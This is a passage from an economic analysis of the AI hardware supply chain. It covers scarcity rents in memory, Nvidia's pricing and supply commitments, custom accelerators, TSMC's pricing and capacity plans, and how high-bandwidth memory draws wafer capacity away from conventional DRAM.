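With strictly fixed proportions the first term disappears. If buyers cut their purchases of systems by 1% for every 1% rise in the price, a 10% rise in the price of memory has these effects:

| Memory's share of cost | Fall in memory bought, no substitution | Fall in memory bought, substitution elasticity of 0.5 |
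|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 68% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

*The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) explains that the third condition, that a small cost share makes demand for an input less elastic, holds only if demand for the product is more elastic than substitution between inputs. Otherwise a small share makes demand more elastic. *Notes on Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2017) calls this rule "more like a riddle" than a law. A finished accelerator design allows hardly any substitution between inputs, so Marshall's version holds.

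Hicks also treated an input's share of cost as constant, a slip that *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) corrects. The share changes with the input's price unless the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. With fixed proportions, it rises as the price rises. If logic and memory both cost $10, memory is half the cost of a system. If the price of memory doubles, its share is two thirds, and at $90, the price in the first example, it is nine tenths. An input that captures a large scarcity rent can't remain a small part of the cost, so a shortage gradually undermines Marshall's third condition.

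Memory clearly no longer meets that condition, though estimates of its share differ widely. TrendForce expects DRAM and NAND flash to account for 47% of the big cloud providers' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects memory to exceed 30% of spending on Nvidia systems by the end of 2026 and 40% in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis：在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%，并在2027年超过40%*. These are shares of different totals, but TrendForce's 68% looks too high. If servers and related equipment take 60–75% of capex, as Alphabet's and Microsoft's recent figures suggest, memory at 68% would leave almost nothing for processors. SemiAnalysis's lower estimate is still well above the 10–20% that some of its clients assumed in February.

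The second condition seems to hold for now. Nishball and colleagues report that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia accelerator two generations older than Rubin, on a one-year contract rose by 40% from its low in October 2025. Buyers with other options wouldn't pay more for ageing chips. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC said in October that demand exceeded supply, even after it had checked its customers' finances and access to power, and that 2027 would be tighter still. But TSMC has an interest in saying so, and the cloud providers' free cash flow has fallen sharply. If the price rose by 10%, a provider with a fixed budget would have to buy about 9% fewer systems.

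The fourth condition helps memory makers little, because TSMC's advanced wafers have many other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took only about 11% of leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025. A shortage of HBM doesn't force TSMC to cut its prices when phone makers want the wafers. In the two-input example, by contrast, idle logic makers might even sell below $10 for a while, because they have already paid for their factories.

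### Using less memory in each accelerator

The first condition is weaker than it looks because, although an accelerator can't work without memory, its designer can choose how much to include. Marshall noted that people would use less plaster in their houses if plastering became more expensive, and that brewers could vary the amount of hops in their ale. The additional hops were worth the extra that drinkers would pay for a hoppier ale.

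Nvidia may use less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than planned in Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in the second half of 2027. Its original plan used stacks of 12 DRAM chips. In August, TrendForce reported in *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) that Nvidia was also evaluating stacks of eight, and that several cloud providers were considering less HBM for their own accelerators. By September, Nvidia was moving towards the smaller stacks, according to Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026). The smaller stacks use a third fewer DRAM chips but needn't slow the flow of data to the processor, which depends mainly on the number of stacks and their connections, according to SemiAnalysis in Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*. SemiAnalysis also argues that this speed matters more than memory capacity for running AI models.

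In the two-input example, suppose the 80 units of memory are stacks of 12 chips, or 960 chips in total. Suppose also that a system with an eight-chip stack is worth $90 to buyers, compared with $100 for one with a 12-chip stack. Builders can then use all 100 logic units by making 40 systems with 12-chip stacks and 60 with eight-chip stacks. The four extra chips in a 12-chip stack add $10 of value, so a memory chip sells for $2.50. The price of a 12-chip stack falls from $90 to $30, and the price of a logic unit rises from $10 to $70.

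The memory makers' surplus falls from $6,400 to $1,600 and the logic makers' rises from nothing to $6,000, even though nobody builds a new factory. The drop would be smaller if buyers valued the extra memory more. If they valued the smaller system at $80, for example, the large stack would sell for $60. Real memory makers can also use their wafers for conventional DRAM, which is scarce too. TrendForce expects HBM suppliers to keep their pricing power throughout 2027, with shipments growing by 50–60% and demand growing faster. Redesign takes time, so a sudden shortage can push prices much higher than a lasting one would.

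### Shortage or lasting advantage

A rival explanation is that high profits in the chip supply chain last because competitors can't match a supplier's technology, customers would find it expensive to switch, or an industry has built its software and equipment around one company's standard. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, attributes TSMC's bargaining power to its lead in process technology and its manufacturing scale. Nishball and colleagues say that Nvidia keeps an advantage in software and reliability even where customers have alternatives.

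Both explanations can be true of the same company. Suppose that half of the 100 logic units come from a better maker, whose chip makes a system worth $100, while a rival's chip makes one worth $70. With 80 units of memory, some of the rival's chips go unsold and the rest sell for $10. Memory then sells for $60 and the better logic chip for $40. If memory capacity rises to 120, memory falls to $10, the rival's chip rises to $60 and the better chip to $90. The better maker earns $30 more per chip than its rival in both cases because of its technology. The other $50 of surplus per system goes to the makers of whichever part is scarce.

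The best evidence of why a supplier is profitable is therefore what it earns once customers can buy as much of its product as they want. Any economic profit that then disappears was a scarcity rent, but if a large part survives several years of ample supply, the supplier has a lasting advantage. When memory was plentiful in 2023, for example, SK hynix lost money despite its expertise in HBM.

TSMC's record is harder to interpret. Its packaging shortage eased during 2025, but its gross margin still rose. *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era*, an independent blog post, puts the margin at 59.9% for 2025, and it had reached about 66% by the third quarter of 2026. Advanced logic had become scarce in the meantime, so the increase may not be a sign of lasting strength. Nvidia's strength hasn't been clearly tested either, because its market has kept growing.

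Most of the memory makers' current profit looks like scarcity rent. Better technology would mainly enrich the leading supplier, but a shortage enriches them all, and Micron's margins are high even though SK hynix is usually regarded as the leader in HBM. *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era* gives Micron's gross margin in early 2026 as 74%, with a forecast of about 81% for the following quarter. Prices of ordinary server memory, which all three big makers produce, have also multiplied. Technology still affects how long this profit lasts, since very few companies know how to add HBM capacity.

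### Whether profits are moving to AI model companies

In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues argued that AI laboratories such as Anthropic had begun to capture most of the new value. They reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to more than $44 billion since the start of the year. They estimated that its gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to more than 70%, because better chips and software cut the cost of each answer faster than the price fell. They expect these margins to largely survive competition, because customers pay extra for the best models and no laboratory has enough computing capacity to serve everyone.

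A second piece of evidence is that suppliers charge less than they could. By one estimate, a company that rents out Rubin accelerators needs $4.92 an hour for each one to earn a 15.6% return, while customers could pay up to $12.25 an hour before computing on Rubin became more expensive than on the previous generation. Nvidia could claim the difference by raising its prices. The $12.25 figure relies on advertised speeds, so the real gap may be smaller.

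The margin estimates come from SemiAnalysis's own model, not from Anthropic's accounts, and leave out the cost of training new models. The laboratories' gains also may not outlast their supply contracts. *AI Value Capture Contract Cycle*, an unsigned memo, accepts that the laboratories have a surplus but expects new terms for memory, chips and cloud computing to test it between late 2026 and 2027. Cloud providers already get a share of these gains. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), also at SemiAnalysis, attribute a rise of about two percentage points in the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business mainly to customers' spending on Anthropic's Claude models.

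In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach (2026) doubts that model companies can keep high margins. He points to a freely available Chinese model that matched one of Anthropic's on some benchmarks at a thirtieth of the price. However, the investment firm Activant Capital found that open models led by volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while revenue was concentrating in closed ones. This suggests that matching a benchmark score isn't enough to win the customers who pay most.

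Suppliers still seem to earn far more than the laboratories. Anthropic's revenue of $44 billion a year, a figure from the spring, is $11 billion a quarter. Nvidia, SK hynix, TSMC and Broadcom together earned $133 billion of economic profit in their latest quarters, about twelve times as much. Even several times Anthropic's revenue would fall well short of the four suppliers' profit.

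## Accelerator designers, foundries and packaging

Nvidia sells its finished systems for about four times what they cost to produce. Some customers are designing their own chips to keep more of that difference. TSMC could also capture more of it by raising prices, but so far it has raised them slowly.

### How Nvidia sets its prices

Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own central processors (CPUs), with the networking that links them into one machine. Selling the whole rack earns Nvidia a margin on CPUs and networking equipment that customers might otherwise buy from Intel or Broadcom. 郑 (2026) reports in *业绩超预期、首次提前一年给营收指引，英伟达盘后涨超4%* that Nvidia saw about $20 billion of demand for its server CPUs in August. It expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028.

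The same report puts Nvidia's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data-centre power at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. A data centre has a limited power supply, so buyers care how much computing each gigawatt yields. If a new generation doubled that output and the price of computing fell by 20%, a gigawatt would bring in 60% more revenue, and the buyer could pay 60% more for equipment without spending a larger share of its revenue. Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt also rises by 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. Part of this increase reflects higher memory costs and the fact that Nvidia now supplies more of the equipment in a data centre.

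Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Each launch lets Nvidia set a new price without visibly raising the old one, and sales move to the new product quickly. Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The yearly schedule also makes it harder for others to compete, since a company that takes three years to develop a chip has to design it against Nvidia products that haven't launched yet.

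Nvidia earns most of the value of its software through hardware prices. CUDA, its main programming system, is free to download, but programs written for it need changes to run on other companies' accelerators. Software also keeps old chips useful. According to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026), a report on Nvidia's November investor call, some customers have renewed multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price. If a $30,000 accelerator lasts six years instead of four, its yearly cost falls from $7,500 to $5,000, before interest. A buyer who expects six years of use can justify paying more upfront.

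Nvidia says it charges all customers on the same basis and gives priority to those whose sites and funding are ready. It therefore rations part of its output instead of auctioning it. Uniform pricing also makes discounts expensive. With a 75% gross margin, a 10% price cut reduces gross profit from $75 to $65 per $100 of original price. Nvidia would have to sell 15% more units to make up the difference, which it can't do while it is short of parts.

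### Passing on the cost of memory

A company's gross margin determines how much it must raise its price when costs go up:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

At a 75% margin, the price is four times the cost, so the company has to raise its price by $4 for every $1 of added cost to keep that margin. The table shows four responses to a $5 increase in the memory cost of a product that originally sells for $100 and costs $25 to produce.

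| Response | New price | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | $100 | $70 | 70.0% |
| Add only the extra cost | $105 | $75 | 71.4% |
| Aim for a 72.5% margin | $109 | $79 | 72.5% |
| Keep the 75% margin | $120 | $90 | 75.0% |

Keeping the margin at 75% would raise profit per unit by $15, but only if customers accepted a 20% price increase because one part had become more expensive.

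Nvidia doesn't expect to keep its 75% margin. In November it forecast a low of 71–72% for the quarter to January, followed by 72–73% in fiscal 2028. Both forecasts are unchanged from August, although Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to 75%. Its margin in the latest quarter was 74.8%, above the forecast of about 74%, partly because it sold a more profitable mix of products.

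Nvidia expects revenue to grow from $115.8 billion to $130 billion in the current quarter. At a margin of 71.5%, its production costs would rise from about $29 billion to $37 billion, an increase equal to 55% of the additional revenue. The quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%.

Nvidia has to raise prices slightly faster than its costs rise to lift its margin from 71.5% to 72.5%. If unit costs stayed the same, a 3.6% price increase would be enough, but if they rose by 10%, prices would have to rise by 14%. Costs will probably go up. 권 and 황 (2026) report in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"* that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that memory prices had risen more than expected and would be higher still in 2027. They also say the forecast recovery in margins relies partly on higher product prices.

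By November, Kress was also interim chief executive, after Jensen Huang resigned. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. Management said it was confident in its prices but might adjust them if competition changed. So Nvidia plans to raise prices by more than its added costs, but not by enough to restore a 75% margin.

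A gross margin of 72.5% instead of 75% would affect Nvidia's gross profit much less than its expected revenue growth would. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion this fiscal year and $740 billion in the next. On $740 billion, the lower margin would reduce gross profit by about $19 billion, while the growth in revenue would add more than $200 billion.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

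Nvidia secures scarce parts by committing to buy them years in advance. Its supply commitments have grown almost eightfold in a year:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The 2025 figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's financial commentary. Most of the $160 billion increase between April and July was for memory. At the margin forecast for fiscal 2028, Nvidia's production costs that year would be about $204 billion, so the October commitments equal nearly two years of production costs. Some supply agreements run until the end of the decade, so the commitments don't all fall due within two years.

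News reports also give a figure of $540 billion, but it covers more than supplies. Shilov describes it as total commitments to suppliers and customers, while Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, also gives $390 billion for supply commitments alone. Adding Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees, under which it would cover certain obligations if customers couldn't, brings the total to $508 billion. The remaining $32 billion may include agreements to rent computing from cloud companies, which Nvidia listed separately a year ago at $26 billion. The full breakdown should appear in Nvidia's quarterly filing, which it usually publishes with its results. This time, Nvidia said the filing would follow in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

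Suppliers are more willing to add capacity when a customer has promised to buy the output. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the small, dense circuit boards beneath packaged chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced in a November press release that Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production is due to start in the second half of 2027, and the full expansion is planned for the third quarter of 2028. Without Nvidia's commitment, Kinsus would have to bet on demand almost two years away. Nvidia has also expanded its arrangements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates and with Amkor and SPIL for packaging.

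These agreements can also keep parts from competitors. Capacity that Kinsus dedicates to Nvidia is not available to AMD or Google, and the same is true of memory. Nvidia said in August that its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 reflected what it could deliver, and that demand was growing faster. When it raised the forecast in November, it cited more support from suppliers. For now, each extra dollar of parts can bring in about four dollars of revenue, so Nvidia has a strong reason to commit early.

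If demand falls, Nvidia still has to take the parts or pay to get out of the contracts. This has already happened on a small scale with its H20 chips. Game Industry Library (2025) attributes the $4.5 billion H20 charge to excess stock and purchase obligations, after the United States began to require licences for exports to China. By October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licences it received.

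A 10% loss on Nvidia's current $390 billion of commitments would be $39 billion, half of its latest quarterly operating profit. A 30% loss would be $117 billion, one and a half times that profit. Nvidia could still use many of the parts in later products, which would limit the damage. Memory bought at a fixed price is riskier. If half of the commitments were for memory and market prices halved, Nvidia would pay almost $100 billion more than a competitor buying the same parts later. It would struggle to pass that on to customers because the competitor could charge less.

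If AI spending fell, Nvidia could be left with too many parts just as the customers it has guaranteed ran out of money. The guarantees have conditions, and Nvidia says its risk is limited, but losses on the parts and the guarantees would probably come at the same time.

Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments also make it less capital-light than its balance sheet suggests. They are about three and a half times its invested capital of $112 billion, which excludes them. Counting them all as capital, at a 10% yearly cost, would cut Nvidia's quarterly economic profit from $59 billion to $49 billion, barely more than SK hynix's. That overstates the cost, since Nvidia hasn't yet paid most of the money, but it does bear part of the risk of its suppliers' factories without owning them.

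### When customers design their own chips

A cloud provider that designs its own accelerator avoids paying most of Nvidia's margin, but it usually hires a design partner to turn its plans into a chip that a foundry can make. Google, for example, has worked with Broadcom on several generations of TPU.

A cloud provider could design its own version of the hypothetical accelerator described earlier, which Nvidia sells for $30,000. If it spends $2 billion on the design and orders 500,000 chips, the design costs $4,000 per chip. Its partner buys the same parts and charges $10,000 for each finished chip. The middle column below shows the result if the new chip does as much work as Nvidia's, and the last column shows the result if it does only 70% as much, so the provider needs more chips for the same amount of computing.

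| Where the $30,000 goes | Nvidia chip | Equally good custom chip | Custom chip with 70% of the performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory maker | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,300 |
| Foundry and packaging | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| Nvidia | $25,000 | – | – |
| Design partner | – | $5,000 | $7,100 |
| Provider's own design work | – | $4,000 | $5,700 |
| Provider's saving | – | $16,000 | $10,000 |

The provider keeps the largest part of Nvidia's former margin, and the design partner gets a smaller part. The foundry sells more only if the custom chip is less efficient and the provider therefore needs more silicon. TSMC also benefits because having several strong customers is safer than having one.

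Whether the project is worthwhile depends on volume. Each chip that performs as well as the one it replaces saves $20,000 before design costs, so the provider has to use 100,000 of them to recover its $2 billion. The largest cloud providers can use that many, but most companies can't. A weaker chip also needs more power and space for the same work, which may matter more than the purchase price if the data centre is already full.

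Custom chips have reached a large scale. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to one million TPUs. In the quarter to 2 August 2026, Broadcom had chip revenue of roughly $21 billion, about 70% of its $29.6 billion total, compared with $89 billion of data-centre revenue at Nvidia in nearly the same period. Broadcom's chip revenue includes networking and other chips as well as custom accelerators. But revenue understates how much computing custom chips provide. In the example above, the design partner charges a third of Nvidia's price for the same chip, so equal revenue would mean three times as many accelerators.

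So far, custom chips have added to cloud providers' purchases from Nvidia rather than replacing them. Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud providers doubled in the year to July, then rose another 23% in three months to $60 billion. Amazon, which designs its own Trainium chips, plans to install two million Nvidia GPUs by the end of fiscal 2029. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the scarce high-bandwidth memory used by the main American designers has also risen.

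Nvidia argues that custom chips will remain limited. 郑 reports that Huang described many of them as specialised for running models within a single cloud, while Nvidia's systems work in every cloud. Kress pointed to customers other than the largest cloud providers. These customers have little interest in designing chips, and they accounted for $47 billion, or about 44%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter.

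The argument is weaker if cloud providers sell their chips to others, as Alphabet already does and Amazon plans to do. Some large model companies are also designing chips. OpenAI has one for running models, called Jalapeño, according to the Chinese outlet iFeng. Nvidia expects the leading AI laboratories to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year. These laboratories have the volume and technical staff to move some of their work to other chips, so they are more likely than a bank or a government to push Nvidia to lower its prices.

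While memory and advanced wafers are scarce, a cloud provider that designs its own chip still has to compete with Nvidia for them, and Nvidia can sell everything it makes. Once supply meets demand, a customer with a cheaper alternative can buy less from Nvidia.

### Why TSMC raises prices slowly

TSMC's charge is a small part of the price of an accelerator. In the invented example, a 10% increase in that charge would add $200 to the cost of a $30,000 product. Nvidia could easily absorb that, although if it wanted a 75% margin on the added cost, it would charge its customers $800 more. With advanced chips in short supply, TSMC could probably raise prices by far more than the 5–10% it plans for 2027.

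Part of that planned rise will only cover higher costs. Factories outside Taiwan are more expensive to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, compared with almost two in 2026. If volumes and other costs stayed the same, a 5% price increase would raise its gross margin by about 1.6 points, roughly enough to offset the extra reduction beyond 2026. A 10% increase would add about three points, which would more than offset it.

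TSMC doesn't seem to need higher prices to pay for its expansion. In the third quarter, it generated about twice as much cash from operations as it spent on factories and equipment, and it ended the quarter with $126 billion of cash and securities. Its restraint on prices seems meant to keep customers for the next decade.

Foundry customers choose a manufacturing process years before they sell a chip. They adapt the design to that process, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work. This lets TSMC raise prices on existing designs, but it has a reason not to raise them too far, because a customer that paid a steep surcharge this year could give its next design to Samsung or Intel. TSMC would lose those orders several years later, when it will need them for the factories it is building now.

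At the latest quarter's rate, TSMC's revenue is about $187 billion a year. An additional 10% price increase would bring in about $19 billion a year, or $37 billion over two years of shortage. If customers later moved 10% of their orders elsewhere, TSMC would lose about $12 billion of gross profit a year, so three years of lost business would cancel the gain. The actual loss would be larger because TSMC would still bear the cost of its idle machines.

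High prices could also help a competitor catch up. Suppose TSMC charges $20,000 for a wafer, and a rival with lower yields must charge $24,000 for the same number of working chips. Customers have little reason to buy from the rival. If TSMC raised its price to $28,000, the rival could undercut it and still make money, and the extra production would help it improve its yields. The rival might then be able to compete even if TSMC cut its price again.

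TSMC also sells to customers with much thinner margins than Nvidia. Smartphones brought in 21% of its third-quarter revenue, and the company said rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. It could charge AI customers more than phone makers, but many of these customers use the same processes and would notice the price difference.

Even so, TSMC's prices are not low. Its gross margin has risen since 2025 partly because of better use of its factories and a richer mix of products, and probably partly because of higher prices. TSMC has profited from the shortage, but much less than the memory makers have.

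### TSMC's expansion

TSMC plans record capital expenditure of $60–64 billion in 2026. It hasn't given a figure for 2027, saying only that its total for 2026 to 2028 would be much higher than for the previous three years. Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October call cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. These forecasts are 21% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 range.

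TSMC plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six abroad. Several will make 3-nanometre chips, which is unusual because the company normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, then invests in the next one.

| 3-nanometre factory | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
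| Arizona, second factory | Building finished, machines being installed | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second factory | On schedule | 2028 |
| Tainan, further factory | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |

TSMC's new factory in Tainan should therefore begin volume production 15 to 20 months after it was announced. That is about as fast as the company can respond, since it already has staff, suppliers and other factories nearby. Even in Arizona, where the building is finished, TSMC needs most of another year to install and adjust the machines. Output also takes time to build up after production starts, so capital spending decided today will add little supply before 2028.

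TSMC is adding some capacity more quickly by converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving work between older and newer production lines. It also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027. These steps could ease the shortage, but each conversion takes capacity away from another product.

To reduce the risk of building too much, TSMC plans capacity with its customers and their customers, and it has sent staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres. These steps don't protect TSMC if cloud providers finish the data centres and then can't earn enough from them. A $62 billion investment written off over five years costs $12.4 billion a year, whether or not the factories are busy.

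### Why packaging is easier to expand

Packaging didn't earn a large scarcity rent when it was the main bottleneck, likely partly because TSMC sells packaging together with its wafers and cares about the profit on both. Charging more for packaging would have limited its wafer sales. Another likely reason is that outside companies can do part of the work. Amkor and SPIL are expanding packaging capacity for Nvidia's current and future products, whereas no outside company can simply copy TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

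Packaging is getting harder again because packages are becoming larger. Chipmakers measure their size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC now makes packages five times that size and says it knows of no other company that can. It is developing packages of nine and 14 reticles, which would hold more logic and memory.

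Larger packages waste more of a round wafer. At five reticles, a square package is about 65 millimetres across, and 12 of them fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, covering 73% of it. At 14 reticles, each side is about 110 millimetres, and only three packages fit, covering 51%. The number of packages per wafer would fall by three quarters, while the area of each would rise less than threefold. A single defect would also ruin a more expensive set of chips.

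TSMC's CoPoS process replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less area at the edges. The company presents it as a way to control future costs. If it works, packaging capacity could grow faster than the number of wafers processed. Until then, the number of packaging wafers is a poor guide to how many accelerators TSMC can finish, because that depends heavily on package size.

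### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Intel and Samsung are the only other companies close to making the most advanced logic chips for outside customers at scale. The shortage helps both, since customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC have a reason to try them. In July 2025 Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla through 2033. The contract is significant for Samsung, but it averages about $2 billion a year, roughly 1% of TSMC's current revenue.

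Intel has tried to gain an advantage by adopting new equipment early. In 2023 it received the first of ASML's High-NA lithography machines, which print finer patterns. TSMC plans to begin using them only in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, denied that waiting would put TSMC behind. He said more customers were helping to develop A14, the process due to enter volume production in 2028, than had helped with the 2-nanometre process at the same stage.

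This is better evidence of TSMC's position than its present sales, because it concerns chips that customers will buy later, when the current shortage may have eased. But it comes from TSMC itself, and working on a process doesn't oblige a customer to order from it. Nvidia or Apple could develop a product with TSMC and still give a less important chip to Intel. Even a small order elsewhere would help them negotiate prices with TSMC.

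TSMC appears to take that possibility seriously. Wei said the company did not intend to leave business to others, and its additional 3-nanometre factories should leave fewer unmet orders for competitors to fill. Competitors are more likely to win packaging work than orders for the most advanced wafers, because a customer can have TSMC make the chip and another company package it.

Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk, looked like a more direct challenge but may end up as an extension of TSMC. The two sides are discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. Wei said various arrangements were possible, provided TSMC operated the factory. A deal would give TSMC more American capacity, and someone else might pay for part of it. TSMC is separately considering a site in Texas.

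If the talks fail, Terafab would need a manufacturing process, experienced staff and machines that are already in short supply. TSMC takes most of a year to start volume production in a finished building, even with a process it already runs elsewhere, and a newcomer would take much longer. Terafab is therefore unlikely to affect TSMC's prices before the factories now under construction do.

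## How high-bandwidth memory draws capacity from ordinary DRAM

TSMC can't finish an AI accelerator without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in the same factories as conventional DRAM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron need years to build new factories, so for now much of the additional HBM displaces conventional DRAM. Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20% now (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*).

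### Making an HBM stack

An HBM chip starts much like any other DRAM chip, as one of hundreds on a wafer. The maker also etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between stacked chips.

After testing the chips, the maker fixes the wafer to a temporary support and grinds down its back until the copper in the vias shows. It adds metal bumps, cuts the wafer into chips and stacks them, usually eight or 12 high, so that the bumps on each chip meet the vias of the next. Heat joins the bumps, and a filling material between the chips holds the stack together and helps cool it. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives a height limit of 775 micrometres. A stack of 12 memory chips and a base chip therefore has less than 60 micrometres for each layer, about the thickness of a human hair.

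The base chip, or base die, is the logic chip at the bottom of the stack, and it drives the connections to the processor. With HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, the base die is moving to the processes that foundries use for logic chips (Sean, *HBM Base Die, Explained*, 2026). SK hynix made its own base dies up to the previous generation, HBM3E, and now uses TSMC's process. Samsung has its own foundry. Micron makes its HBM4 base die in-house, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

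According to *HBM3E vs HBM4* (Sean, 2026), HBM4 doubles the width of the connection to the processor to 2,048 bits. Micron's version sends more than 11 gigabits a second over each of the 2,048 lines, for a total of about 2.8 terabytes a second per stack.

The maker then tests the finished stack and ships it to TSMC or another packaging company. A stack is very hard to take apart, so one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If the maker adds each layer successfully 98% of the time, 85% of eight-chip stacks will work but only 78% of 12-chip stacks will. Spare circuits can make some of the faulty stacks usable.

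### Fewer bits from each wafer

The trade ratio, the number of conventional bits given up for each bit of HBM, depends mostly on the chip's design. In a talk reported by Tom's Hardware, Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, compared HBM with DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, blocks of memory that can work in parallel, while a DDR5 chip has 32. The extra banks need more wiring and power circuits, and the vias also take up space. In return, one HBM3E chip can supply 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about eight for a DDR5 chip.

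HBM's lower yields widen the difference. Suppose an HBM chip needs 2.1 times as much area per bit as a DDR5 chip, 80% of HBM chips work compared with 90% of DDR5 chips, and 78% of finished HBM stacks work. The trade ratio is then 2.1 × (90 ÷ 80) ÷ 0.78, or about three.

Micron has said since 2024 that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM to produce the same number of bits. In June 2026 it said the ratio for HBM was more than three and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives a range of three to four. Neither figure is for HBM4 alone, but three to four is a reasonable estimate for it. Asked whether newer products were closing the gap, Sreeramaneni said it was "definitely not getting better".

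We can check these figures against the estimates of industry-wide output in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). We calculated the last column from the other two.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

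The implied ratios are slightly lower than Micron's, probably because conventional DRAM includes older products with fewer bits per wafer than DDR5. Rounding also affects the ratios, since a bit share of 8.5% instead of 9% would raise the 2026 ratio to three.

If the industry added no wafers in 2027, HBM's growth from 22% to 30% of wafers would cut conventional DRAM output by about 10%. At a trade ratio of three, total DRAM bits would fall by about 6%, even with every factory full. 卜 suggests that the squeeze on conventional DRAM could be two or three times the change in HBM's wafer share. That estimate counts the trade ratio twice, because the wafer share already reflects HBM's larger chips.

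Makers can offset some of the loss by moving to newer processes, which fit more bits on each wafer. In *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), TrendForce expected newer processes to provide most of the growth in DRAM output in 2026 and additional wafers to provide very little.

### The lowest price a maker should accept

A maker that turns a wafer into HBM gives up the money it could have earned from conventional DRAM. With a trade ratio of three, each gigabit of HBM has to bring in at least as much as three gigabits of conventional DRAM would, plus the additional cost of turning chips into a stack:

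**lowest HBM price per gigabit = conventional price per gigabit × trade ratio + extra packaging cost per gigabit of HBM**

The cost of the wafer doesn't affect the comparison because the maker pays it whether it produces high-bandwidth memory or conventional DRAM. The extra packaging cost is the cost of the base die, stacking and additional testing, minus what the maker would have spent packaging the conventional chips.

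Makers don't publish the extra cost of packaging HBM, but it is probably small. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts the total cost of making HBM at roughly three times that of conventional DRAM. The trade ratio (the wafer capacity HBM uses per bit, relative to conventional DRAM) would alone explain nearly all of that difference.

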